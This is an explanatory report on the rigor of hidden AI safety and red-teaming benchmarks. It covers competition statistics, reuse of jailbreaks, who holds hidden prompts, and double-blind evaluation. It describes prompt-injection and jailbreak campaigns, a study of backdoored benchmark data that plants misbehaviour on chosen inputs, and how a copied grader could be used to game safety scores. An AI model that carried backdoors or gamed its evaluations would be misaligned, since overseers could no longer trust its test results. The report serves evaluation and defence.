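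The two scoring rounds had 18,422 battles. Attackers won 19.6% of those in which the defending program ran properly. Defenders' loss rates ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%, but the lowest rate comes from only 438 battles, about half the usual number, because that defender's program often broke down.

The same organisers wrote both groups of scenarios, so the hidden ones did not come from a separate source. They have since released all 31 scenarios with the records of the battles. Anyone can now check the results, but a future competition will need new scenarios for scoring.

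### Are competitions the most rigorous form of evaluation?

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field should trust competitions above other tests. Sculley and colleagues wrote the paper at Kaggle, a competition website owned by Google, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They consider a test leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. If that is right, any fixed test is compromised the first time it is used, and the fairest comparison is to test all models at once on tasks that none of them has seen. In some Kaggle competitions, teams submit their models, and Kaggle runs them on hidden data without network access. Nobody can reproduce such a test later under the same conditions, but Sculley and colleagues would accept this and repeat the procedure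 with new tasks.

Red-teaming competitions also produce fresh material, but their participants supply attacks rather than models. Kaggle gives every model the same questions, while each model in Gray Swan's arenas faces whatever attacks participants try on it. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so by Sculley and colleagues' rule, any attack on them has leaked once someone tries it. A benchmark made from those attacks is another fixed test, and Zou, of Gray Swan, warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that tests with predefined, non-adaptive attacks create a false sense of security.

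Uneven effort is a more serious problem for comparing models. In the 2026 arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Suppose experts succeed in 5% of their attempts on either of two models, and novices succeed in 1%. If experts make 8,000 of the 10,000 attempts on the first model but only 2,000 of the 10,000 on the second, the measured success rates will be 4.2% and 1.8%, even though the models are equally robust.

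Dziemian and colleagues reply that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. But the number of attackers is a poor measure of their skill when 50 of them do most of the attacking. Comparing how the same participants did on different models would be more convincing.

Prizes can also influence which targets participants attack. The 2025 challenge based its prizes partly on the total number of successful attacks, which gave participants a reason to concentrate on weak models. LLMail-Inject gave more points for harder levels.

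Participants can also reuse attacks that work, so successes are not independent discoveries. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks in the 2026 arena worked on nine models. Reuse is particularly unfair to a model that joins late, since participants may already have attacks that work. Zou and colleagues warn that the late arrival of OpenAI's o3 in the 2025 challenge may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

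Abdelnabi and colleagues reduce both problems by counting teams instead of attempts. Their team success rate is the number of teams that solved a level divided by the number that tried it, so a team that sends 5,000 variants counts once. On the level where the attack also had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams targeting GPT-4o-mini got past a text filter, and 16.6% got past all the defences combined. For someone worried about a determined attacker, these figures are more useful than a success rate per message, though they still depend on which teams chose to try which level.

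A deadline also matters more in red teaming than Sculley and colleagues' experience with Kaggle suggests. They report that combining entries seldom improves much on the best one, which they take as a sign that competitors have found nearly everything in the data. In the 2026 arena, successful attacks on each model were still accumulating at a roughly steady rate when it closed. Some were surely repeats, but it would be wrong to assume that participants had run out of ideas.

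Large differences between models are probably still real. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's centre for testing AI, also emphasises how sharply the models differed. Attacks succeeded least often against Opus 4.5, both in the live competition and when the same 2,679 attacks were rerun against every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst by a wide margin in the live competition, but Qwen3 VL 235B and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse than it in the reruns.

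Security Arena avoided uneven effort by running every attacking program against every other team's defence in all 21 scenarios. But the attacks came from language models, which may refuse to try things that a person would. An organiser who wants human attackers could assign each participant several models at random and require the same number of attempts on each. This would make the comparison fairer, but participants could no longer concentrate on the one model they thought they could break.

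## How much outside attackers rely on publicly known jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks circulate on forums and websites, where developers can collect and train on them. If outsiders' submissions to bounties and competitions are mostly variants of these jailbreaks, a test built from those submissions will partly measure how closely a developer keeps up with public jailbreaks. Few studies have measured this overlap directly, and the best studies of copying are several years old.

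### Early evidence of copying

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Participants saw no example jailbreaks beforehand, didn't talk to one another and could try as often as they liked. They rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the 46 who chose 6 or more formed the expert group. The paper reports that 41 experts, or 95.3%, imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree. 41 out of 46 is actually 89.1%, but either figure means that nearly all the experts did so.

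They mostly borrowed ideas. Experts often reused keywords and names from well-known jailbreaks but carried out the same strategies in quite different ways, so the figure doesn't mean that 41 people pasted in text from a website.

Similarity to public jailbreaks doesn't prove copying either. Most of the 46 novices began by asking directly for the story, which never worked. Some then came up with strategies like the public ones on their own. Yu and colleagues also found that the novices' prompts were more varied than the experts', and they suggest this is because the novices were less influenced by known examples.

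The study used one task and a very old model. Participants received a $15 gift card whatever they did, so they had little reason to look for anything new. Someone attacking a 2026 model for a large prize would probably have to change a familiar jailbreak substantially before it worked.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. They grouped the jailbreaks by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, and found 131 families. Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later.

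This pattern weakened towards the end of the year. From September 2023, websites supplied over three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the larger families appeared on only one site. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Discord users had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Attackers can therefore know about an attack for a long time without developers knowing about it.

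In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Many found inspiration in other people's prompts, and one described group chats whose members adopted or discussed each other's ideas. Professional red teamers also used Twitter to build up their tools, and an invitation-only Slack workspace connected professionals from different employers. Developers drew on the same public collections to find weaknesses to fix.

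Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active in online discussions, then asked them to suggest others. This was a good way to study a community that shares its work, but it would have missed attackers who work alone and publish nothing.

### Similar attacks in the 2026 arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena provides newer evidence, although it concerns how much the attacks resembled one another, not how much they resembled public jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues compared successful attacks by meaning. They linked any two whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 (identical texts score 1), treated each set of linked attacks as a group, and kept the groups that covered at least three scenarios. Five groups remained:

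| Group | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Contributors | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 | 0.920 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.829 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 | 0.833 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.991 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 0.845 |

The four groups that reached the most scenarios each came from a single person, but they are not the four largest groups. Group E has the second-highest number of attacks and the same number of models as group A.

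Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because they were all familiar with the same known techniques. This could well explain group E, which had nine contributors. In the other groups, one person reused one template, which they may have invented or adapted from a website. The paper reports no comparison with public collections to show which.

The five groups contain only 117 of the 8,648 successful attacks. But the rest may not all be distinct, because the analysis left out any family of attacks confined to one or two scenarios. For example, the table would not include 50 variants of an attack that someone sent in a single scenario.

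We also can't tell from the earlier Agent Red Teaming challenge whether reuse is increasing. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used a stricter threshold of 0.9 and showed only groups that covered at least five scenarios, so it would have found fewer groups even in the same data. It did find that one attack template, with only small changes for each target, worked in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

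The top 50 participants in the 2026 arena supplied about 88% of its successful attacks, roughly 150 each, compared with two or three each for everyone else. The benchmark limits the number of attacks per model and scenario, but the paper mentions no limit per person.

One good attack idea can also change a model's results. Successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply around the time that participants found templates that worked widely. Both models might have looked safer if nobody had found those templates.

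### Ways to measure novelty

Exact matching, which looks for identical text, is the easiest check to run, but very short attacks can match by coincidence rather than copying. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which several teams discovered the same two-token attack (a token is a word or part of a word).

A bigger problem is that exact matching misses every variant. After an update to ChatGPT in November 2023, Shen and colleagues found that about 71% of the jailbreaks they tested worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 47.7% of the time, and 85.7% of the time after the researchers changed a tenth of the words. Exact matching would count the altered prompts as new, as would a safeguard that recognises particular wording, even though they contain no new idea.

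Evaluators can catch more variants of known jailbreaks by comparing attacks with dated copies of public jailbreak collections. The dates matter because a post that appeared after the attack may have been copied from it. Evaluators also need to check what was public when the developer finished training, which may be long after the attack, to find out whether the developer could have trained on it.

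Such comparisons miss heavily rewritten attacks and anything shared privately, and their results depend on the similarity threshold. Public collections also need cleaning. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) relabelled entries from Shen and colleagues' collection and kept only about a third as reusable jailbreaks. Many of the others were role-play scenarios written for one purpose, and some were harmful requests with no jailbreak. If an evaluator leaves such entries in, an attack may be mistaken for a publicly known jailbreak merely because it resembles a popular role-play prompt.

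Grouping attacks by technique can put variants that look quite different in the same group. Schulhoff and colleagues documented 29 techniques in a collection of over 600,000 prompts, including at least one they believed to be new. But when GPT-4 sorted prompts by technique, its labels matched the researchers' only about 75% of the time. A fixed list also leaves out techniques that nobody has described yet, so a grader may label a new technique as the most similar known one.

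Many attacks belong to several families at once. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) divides techniques into seven families and labels 1,364 conversations from a challenge with 48 students, allowing for combinations. Dziemian and colleagues assigned an average of four strategies to each attempt in their arena. A new combination of four old techniques may be very effective, but it would not appear as new in a count of families.

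The breadth of the families also matters. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained a detector on all but one type of jailbreak, then tested it on the missing type. The detector did almost perfectly on three types from the same broader group, because each time the other two were still in the training data. The more distinct a type was, the less likely the detector was to catch it. An evaluator who wants to test on unfamiliar attacks should therefore hold back the whole group.

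Software testers use a stricter rule and count two reports as the same defect if one repair fixes both. The organisers of a secure-programming contest described in *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) had to judge whether each repair addressed a single defect, and found this their most time-consuming task. This judgement would be even harder with a language model, since training it to resist one attack can change how it responds to many others.

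### How much 1,000 related attacks are worth

The correction used earlier for repeated attempts by one bounty participant also works for families of attacks whose variants tend to succeed or fail together:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. The correlation is 0 if one variant's result is no help in predicting another's, and 1 if all the variants in a family always have the same result. For 1,000 attacks in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.6, we get

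1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 1,000 / 6.4 ≈ 156

So the 1,000 attacks carry about as much information as 156 independent ones. If a system fails on 10% of them, the margin of error is nearly five percentage points, compared with about two if all 1,000 were independent. If it fails on none, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1.9% instead of 0.3%.

Adding variants from the same attack families hardly increases the effective size of the test set. Ten times as many attacks from the same 100 families would raise it only from 156 to 166, whereas adding another 100 families with ten attacks each would double the original 156.

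The effective size falls further when family sizes are uneven, in which case m is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the total number of attacks. Suppose one participant's family of 100 attacks replaces ten of the families of ten. Then m rises from 10 to 19, and the effective size drops to about 85. The evaluator can recover most of the loss by calculating a rate for each family and averaging those rates, which gives an effective size of about 142. But this average gives a rare idea as much weight as a popular one, so it measures something slightly different from the rate across all attacks.

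Piet and colleagues' dataset is a real example of such repetition. It includes 3,000 jailbreaks sampled from only 76 originals, an average of about 39 from each, and paired with different harmful requests. If jailbreaks from the same original had a correlation of 0.6, the 3,000 would be worth at most 125 independent attacks, and fewer in practice because the sample includes popular originals more often.

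The 0.6 is only an illustration. The correlation depends on the system as well as the attacks, so an evaluator has to estimate it from each system's results. It may be close to 1 for a safeguard that detects every variant of a template, and much lower for one that detects only some.

### Real attackers copy too

Many real attackers also copy known jailbreaks, which is a good reason to include them in a test. Shen and colleagues found five that worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

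Piet and colleagues also found that known jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of what a detector learned from one month of data was still useful nine months later. Without any updates, it missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, up from 0.2%.

Their data may make the change look slower than it was. They had no record of how often people used each jailbreak, so they simulated usage from votes on a website. They assumed that novices choose jailbreaks in proportion to total votes, while experienced users choose those that are gaining votes. Older jailbreaks with many votes therefore stayed in the sample for months, whether or not people still used them.

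Whether a test should include known jailbreaks depends on the test's purpose. A test of ordinary misuse estimates how often typical attackers succeed, so it should include known jailbreaks roughly as often as people use them. A developer that has trained its system on them deserves the better score, because its users are better protected. But a test of unforeseen attacks estimates how well the system handles attacks its developer has not seen, so jailbreaks the developer has trained on are useless for that purpose.

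Tests that use only fixed, known prompts are a poor guide to how a defence will handle unforeseen attacks, because they make it look stronger than it is. Dziemian and colleagues point out that newer attacks, adapted to the defence, easily beat some defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

### Getting newer attacks and reporting them separately

Organisers could pay extra for new kinds of attack. The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge had prizes for the number of successes, speed and being first to break a target, but the published list has none for novelty. Participants do respond to incentives. In Schulhoff and colleagues' competition, they used GPT-3 least even though it was the default model. The organisers attribute this to a score bonus for attacking ChatGPT and a cash prize for attacking Flan-T5.

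A novelty prize would therefore probably work, but if the organiser checked only for exact matches, participants would change a few words. A better rule might pay $1,000 for the first attack in a family, $100 for the second and nothing after that. People would then argue about which attacks belong to the same family, so the organiser would need to publish the rule beforehand and set aside time for appeals.

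In ordinary software bounties, 30–40% of reports are duplicates even though only the first report of a bug earns a reward, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). Researchers may spend weeks on a bug without knowing someone else has already reported it. An automatic blocklist like LLMail-Inject's can at least reject close copies immediately, without showing participants the earlier attacks.

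Wider recruitment might bring in more ideas. Sharma and colleagues report that most of the people Anthropic invited to its first classifier bounty already had experience with jailbreaking. They were a sensible choice for finding serious weaknesses, but people who have learned from the same forums are likely to try similar things first. Replacing experts with beginners would be a mistake, because Yu and colleagues' novices were more varied but less successful. An organiser could instead recruit experts who work in different languages or have little contact with existing jailbreak communities, and have everyone work alone before opening a shared forum.

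Even with these measures, a collection will contain both known and new attacks, and a single success rate can hide what has changed. Suppose 80% of the attacks in a test are known and 20% are new. A system fails on 8% of the known attacks and 20% of the new ones, or 10.4% overall. Its developer then trains it on public jailbreaks, and the failure rate on known attacks falls to 1%. The overall rate drops by more than half, to 4.8%, although the system is no better at resisting new attacks.

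Reporting the two rates separately would make this obvious. Each rate should come with the number of attack families and contributors, so readers can see whether 500 "new" attacks are all variations on one person's template. "No known public match" would be a more accurate label for the new group, since some of its attacks may have circulated for months on a private Discord server.

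## Who holds the hidden prompts

The custodian of a hidden test can read every item and usually decides who takes the test and which results become public, so outsiders have to trust it. Most custodians so far have been industry consortia such as MLCommons, government institutes, or independent evaluators, including research groups such as Epoch AI and competition operators such as Gray Swan.

| | Industry consortium | Government institute | Independent evaluator |
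|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Members and sponsors, including tested developers | Taxpayers | Donors, clients and sometimes tested developers |
| Who can read the items | Staff, contractors, suppliers and some volunteers | Officials and any outside suppliers | Staff, item writers and anyone the contract names |
| Who may publish | The consortium, for official results | The institute, within its agreements with developers | Depends on the contract |
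| How it secures the items | Confidentiality rules | Government rules for sensitive information | No common standard |
| Who can challenge a result | The tested developer, by asking the consortium | Developers, and outsiders through legislators or information requests | Depends on the evaluator |

The risk of a leak depends on how many people can read the prompts, as well as who employs them. Suppose each reader has a 1% chance per year of leaking something, through carelessness or for money. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5% with five readers and 26% with 30.

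### MLCommons and the companies it tests

MLCommons is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and similar groups. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm paid for the initial work behind AILuminate. Google and Meta were among the four developers whose systems MLCommons tested first because of public interest. Sponsors could also ask to have their own systems included. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) names Peter Mattson as the founder and president of MLCommons, and the AILuminate paper lists his affiliation as Google.

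An engineer from a tested company can help decide what the test covers without seeing an official prompt. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the working group, which is open to anyone, made design decisions such as the choice of hazards by consensus, while contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. At the launch, MLCommons stated that none of the tested models had advance knowledge of the prompts or access to the grader.

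MLCommons has publicly answered the charge that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest. It says that its directors and officers have fiduciary duties to the organisation, that an open process defines the tests, and that several outside vendors write the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat, and it intends to analyse the results for fairness.

Fiduciary duty is a legal constraint, but it is owed to an organisation whose members include the companies being tested. Rivalry among those companies is probably better protection. If the test favoured Meta, Google would have a reason to object and people close enough to notice. But rivalry does not protect against a standard that is too lenient for everyone, because every developer in the working group would benefit from it. A developer with a product launch next month may also put that launch ahead of its long-term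 interests.

Challenging a grade is difficult. A developer can write to MLCommons, which offers to help investigate if the official grade differs greatly from the practice grade. But MLCommons would be reviewing its own work, and it does not show the developer which official prompts the system failed.

Outsiders have even fewer options. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing results from the demo or practice tests. This stops developers from advertising flattering practice scores as official, but it also discourages independent researchers from publishing practice results that cast doubt on an official grade.

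### Why the grader is secret too

MLCommons keeps both its prompts and its grader confidential. Ghosh and colleagues describe in general terms how the grader was built but withhold the exact models, the training data and the rule for combining the models' judgements. MLCommons does not share the training data even with its members.

A developer with a copy of the grader could use it as a filter. The product would run each response through the grader before sending it, and substitute a refusal if the grader classified the response as a violation. The official test would then find no violations, because it would use the same grader.

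Suppose a chatbot gives violating responses to 600 of 12,000 prompts. The grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, so it flags 540 + 228 = 768 responses, a measured violation rate of 6.4%. Using the grader as a filter turns all 768 into refusals. The measured rate falls to 0%, which earns an Excellent grade, but 60 violating responses remain. The true rate is 0.5%, five times the limit for that grade. If the grader caught only 60% of violations, the measured rate would still be 0%, but the true rate would be 2%.

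The filter would make this chatbot safer, but the score would no longer give any information about the violations that remain. The improvement would also probably be smaller in ordinary use than on the benchmark. MLCommons trained parts of the grader on responses to its practice prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that specialising in the benchmark makes a grader much less useful elsewhere.

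Developers can learn about the grader without having a copy of it. The online practice test uses the same private grader, and MLCommons says practice tests let developers see how individual prompts are classified. One run could therefore provide up to 12,000 examples for training an imitation grader. MLCommons does not allow evaluation on demand, which limits how many examples a developer can collect. Its rules also discourage techniques that raise scores without an equal gain in safety, but an imitation grader inside a product would look much like any other safety filter.

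Secrecy also makes it harder to check the grader for bias. The models MLCommons considered for the grader included safety models from Meta, Google and NVIDIA, which all funded the early work. The grader combines several models, partly to prevent one company's model from favouring that company's systems. Outsiders cannot tell which models MLCommons chose or how much weight each one has.

### Government institutes

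A government institute does not depend on sponsors from the industry it tests. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which it acts as a neutral third party. It holds unpublished datasets and tasks provided by outside organisations, and developers volunteer their models for testing.

NIST promises in its *AITE FAQ* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive but unclassified material. According to its *AITE Overview*, it publishes the results for all submitted systems online, with the name of the submitting organisation, so developers cannot hide bad scores. The programme does not yet test safety. It began with tasks on quantum dots, genomics and video, and results from a single model.

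The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of NIST, works more directly on AI safety and security. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analysing data that its owners cannot share. CAISI and OpenMined are studying how to evaluate a system when the benchmark, the model or other data must stay confidential.

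The UK AI Security Institute tried OpenMined's software with Anthropic in 2024, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and part of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a secret to protect. Singapore's AI Safety Institute went further in 2026 by running its own private prompts on one of Google's models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes these prompts as attempts to elicit harmful content relevant to Singapore. A national institute is well placed to hold a set of locally relevant prompts, since AILuminate's prompts reflect American norms.

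Secrecy laws let governments punish leaks more severely than most private custodians can. British officials can be prosecuted for some damaging leaks, while a consortium would usually have to sue for breach of contract. But an institute that classifies its prompts may also have to withhold the results, even when they reveal a serious failure.

A government institute that holds hidden prompts may have to release them under disclosure law. The US Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information obtained from others, which might cover prompts bought from a supplier. Officials would need a different exemption for prompts they wrote themselves, and labelling a file as controlled unclassified information does not provide one. British law has exemptions for national security and commercial interests, but officials generally have to weigh them against the public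 interest in disclosure. An institute should settle its legal basis for withholding prompts before anyone requests them.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. In 2024, NIST announced agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. An institute with only voluntary access cannot require a developer to delete the prompts after a test. It also has a reason to be tactful, because a developer that dislikes a published result might offer less access next time. ExecutiveGov describes CAISI as the industry's primary liaison within the US government for testing and research on commercial AI, so the same office has to examine companies and stay on good terms with them.

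### Independent evaluators and the FrontierMath case

An independent evaluator can avoid industry membership and government diplomacy, but it still needs money and access. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) was set up to develop standards for auditing AI companies. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that its founder is Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief. His background is useful for an auditor, but readers should know about the connection when AVERI assesses OpenAI or its competitors.

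Competition operators have less control over who knows their prompts, because participants write the attacks and most of the targets run on developers' servers. Gray Swan also shares attack data with partner developers, and it will give CAISI data from the 2026 prompt injection competition, which CAISI helped to analyse. CAISI plans to use this data, which includes participants' attack strategies, to improve its own security tests. A government test built from this material could therefore be familiar to the companies being tested, even if it is kept secret from the public.

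The best-known dispute over custody concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. FrontierMath does not test safety, but the same dispute could arise over a safety test. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about a quarter of the problems. According to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after that announcement.

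Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, except for a hold-out set. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Besiroglu also said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

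FrontierMath was therefore hidden from the public and from OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI had access to most of it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it, for example by choosing the model version that scores best.

A hold-out set helps check for such an advantage, but a small one will reveal only large differences. Suppose a developer can see 250 problems and its model solves 25% of them. With a hold-out set of 50 problems, the gap would be clearly more than chance only if the model solved six or fewer (12%). The hold-out problems must also be as difficult as the others, or the comparison will be misleading.

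Most of the damage to Epoch's credibility came from the late disclosure. If it had published the funding and access terms with the first version of the benchmark, readers could have taken them into account when OpenAI announced its score. A custodian that cannot get permission to publish such terms upfront should probably refuse the contract, because it depends on other people's trust.

### Dishonest and careless custodians

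A dishonest custodian could sell prompts to one developer, drop the items a client fails, or adjust the grader after seeing the results. Wu and colleagues study a less obvious danger, in which the supplier of a benchmark or related training data uses it to plant hidden behaviour in other people's models. The tampered data raise a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to train on them, but also make the model misbehave on inputs the attacker has chosen.

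Wu and colleagues tested this on two small open models, using three tasks and five scenarios. Scores rose in all 30 combinations. The trained models misbehaved on at least 82% of the chosen inputs, although only 2% to 10% of the source data had been tampered with. In some scenarios, the developer used a language model to generate new training examples from the test data, then removed those that closely resembled the test. The models still misbehaved at least 90% of the time.

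The attack works only if developers train on the attacker's data or on data derived from it. A custodian that keeps its test secret cannot use those prompts for the attack, but it could tamper with a practice set. A company that sells both tests and training data would find the attack even easier. Developers therefore have a reason of their own to follow MLCommons' advice not to train on its practice prompts.

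Ordinary mistakes are more likely than sabotage. Epoch revised FrontierMath's questions after an internal review found errors in part of the benchmark. Only people with access to a hidden test can find such errors, so if they don't check, systems may get wrong scores for years.

### Checks on the custodian

One remedy is to split custody, so that no single organisation controls the whole test. MLCommons, AVERI and Google DeepMind tried a version of this in August 2026. MLCommons supplied prompts from AILuminate's reserve set, and AVERI ran them on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that secure hardware kept the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator.

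Under this arrangement, the organisation that owns the prompts does not run the test. If AVERI reported a suspicious result, MLCommons would still have the prompts and could arrange another run. But the parties had other ties. MLCommons lists AVERI among the contributors to its working group. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the test, names Google among its early funders, and the hardware belonged to Google's cloud service. These ties don't imply misconduct, but a stricter trial would use hardware and software from organisations with no ties to the tested developer.

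Two custodians could also each hold 6,000 prompts drawn at random from the same pool, so a leak from one would expose only half the test. If a system then failed on 2% of one half and 0.5% of the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. No safety test seems to have been split this way, perhaps because it requires two secure organisations instead of one.

Access logs record who opened which prompts and when. They can help trace a leak, but only if different people have read different prompts. Suppose each reviewer sees a random 500 of 12,000 prompts, and five prompts later leak. The chance that a particular innocent reviewer had seen all five is about one in eight million. If every reviewer can open the whole set, the log will show only that any of them could have leaked the prompts. A second organisation should keep a copy of the log so that an administrator cannot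 erase evidence of their own access. Custodians may keep such logs privately, but none seems to have published one for a hidden safety test.

Outside audits have a longer history in other kinds of testing. Truong and colleagues report that third-party reviewers, including psychometricians, continually monitor the SAT's questions for fairness and consistency. Most similar reviews of hidden AI safety tests, such as those of Scale AI's leaderboards, are still being planned.

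An auditor could start with the appendix to MLCommons' AILuminate paper, which lists about 50 ways a benchmark can fail and records which safeguards the organization has adopted. The appendix also records several gaps, including that MLCommons does not search the internet for leaked prompts, encrypt individual test items or give them unique identifiers.

This candour is useful, but the register is a self-assessment. It identifies the people vouching for each entry only as "Peter and Kurt", presumably Peter Mattson and Kurt Bollacker of MLCommons. The entries are dated 30 January 2015, almost ten years before AILuminate came out. This is surely a typo for 2025, but an outside auditor would probably have caught it.

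An auditor could also check results without reading the whole test. Suppose a custodian helps a client by recording 60 of 12,000 responses as acceptable when they are violations. An auditor who examined 500 randomly chosen responses would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one of the false records. The auditor would also have to see the prompts, so each audit adds to the number of people who could leak them.

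Custodians have used published rules more than any other check, though many of these rules restrict developers more than custodians. Under AILuminate's rules, a developer may not tune a system to refuse questions merely because they concern the tested hazards, or advertise a result for a system whose safety features have changed since the test. MLCommons can respond to violations by restricting the use of its trademarks, correcting the record in public or banning a system permanently, even if the violation was accidental. It relies partly on developers' periodic declarations to detect violations.

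Rules for custodians should cover which results become public. Truong and colleagues report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of anonymous models, and published only the strongest. The same practice could distort a safety test even if no prompt leaked. If 27 versions each had a true violation rate of 2%, and each was tested on 1,000 prompts, the lowest measured rate would be about 1.2% on average. A custodian can prevent this by publishing every result, as NIST does in its new programme, or by deciding beforehand which run will count.

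## Running a hidden test on a model whose owner will not release it

Testing a proprietary model through its ordinary interface gives the owner a copy of every prompt. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The owner wants to keep these private because anyone with a copy could run the model without its safeguards.

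In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights so it could keep its benchmark secret. People who get the weights for other kinds of tests tend to have close ties to the owner, for example as employees. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly.

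### Four arrangements and whom each relies on

| Arrangement | Who could read the prompts | Whom the evaluator must trust | Whom the model's owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | The evaluator | Its own staff and any cloud company it uses | Nobody, because the weights are public |
| Contract against logging | The evaluator and the owner | The owner's honesty and its control of its own systems | Nobody new |
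| Approved testing channel | The evaluator and the owner | The owner, including to test the product that customers get | The evaluator, not to misuse its access |
| Sealed computing environment | The evaluator, if the seal holds | The chip makers, the cloud company and whoever checked the software | The same parties |

The simplest arrangement is for the evaluator to download the model and run it on its own machines, so the prompts never leave them. This works only for models with public weights. Even then, a company may add filters and instructions when it builds a product from the model, so the test results may not apply to the product.

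In a no-logging contract, the owner promises not to store the test prompts or train on them. Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that such contracts and "zero-logging" systems have long kept outside test prompts confidential. An evaluator has no good way to confirm that its prompts stayed confidential, because a leak into training data might show up only as a slightly better score a year later.

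Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, warn that these arrangements can fail by accident. Suppose an engineer turns off the main log for a test, but an error tracker still saves the text of any request that crashes. Months later, another team might collect training data from the error tracker without knowing it contains a test. The evaluator must therefore trust the owner's record-keeping as well as its intentions, and can enforce the contract only if it discovers the breach.

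### Why bulk tests need an approved channel

Model providers watch for accounts that repeatedly ask for harmful material. An evaluator that sends 12,000 such requests looks like an attacker, and the provider may block its account partway through the test. MLCommons therefore runs AILuminate through what it calls whitelisted channels, direct agreements in which providers authorise the test prompts.

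Blocking the evaluator's account can also distort the score. Suppose a model violates the standard on 4% of prompts, and the provider blocks the account after 3,000 of the 12,000. If the evaluator's software counts the error messages from the remaining 9,000 as refusals, it will record 120 violations and a rate of 1%.

An approved channel gives the evaluator access but does not hide the prompts from the owner. Unless the owner separately promises not to log them, the channel may even make them easier to find, since the owner knows which traffic is the test. The owner could also send that traffic to a more cautious version of the product. To check for this without exposing any hidden prompts, the evaluator could send practice prompts through both the channel and several ordinary accounts. With 1,000 prompts each way, the difference between violation rates of 1% and 4% would be far too large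 to attribute to chance.

An approved channel switches off account monitoring, which is one of the safeguards. The violation rate measured this way is a fair estimate for someone who sends one harmful request, but it may overstate what an attacker could achieve by sending thousands of requests from a single account.

MLCommons says no academic benchmark has agreements like these, and cites them as a core reason that testing on this scale needs an independent organisation with established ties to providers. MLCommons has an interest in that conclusion, but a small research group would probably struggle to negotiate separate terms with a dozen companies.

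### How a sealed environment works

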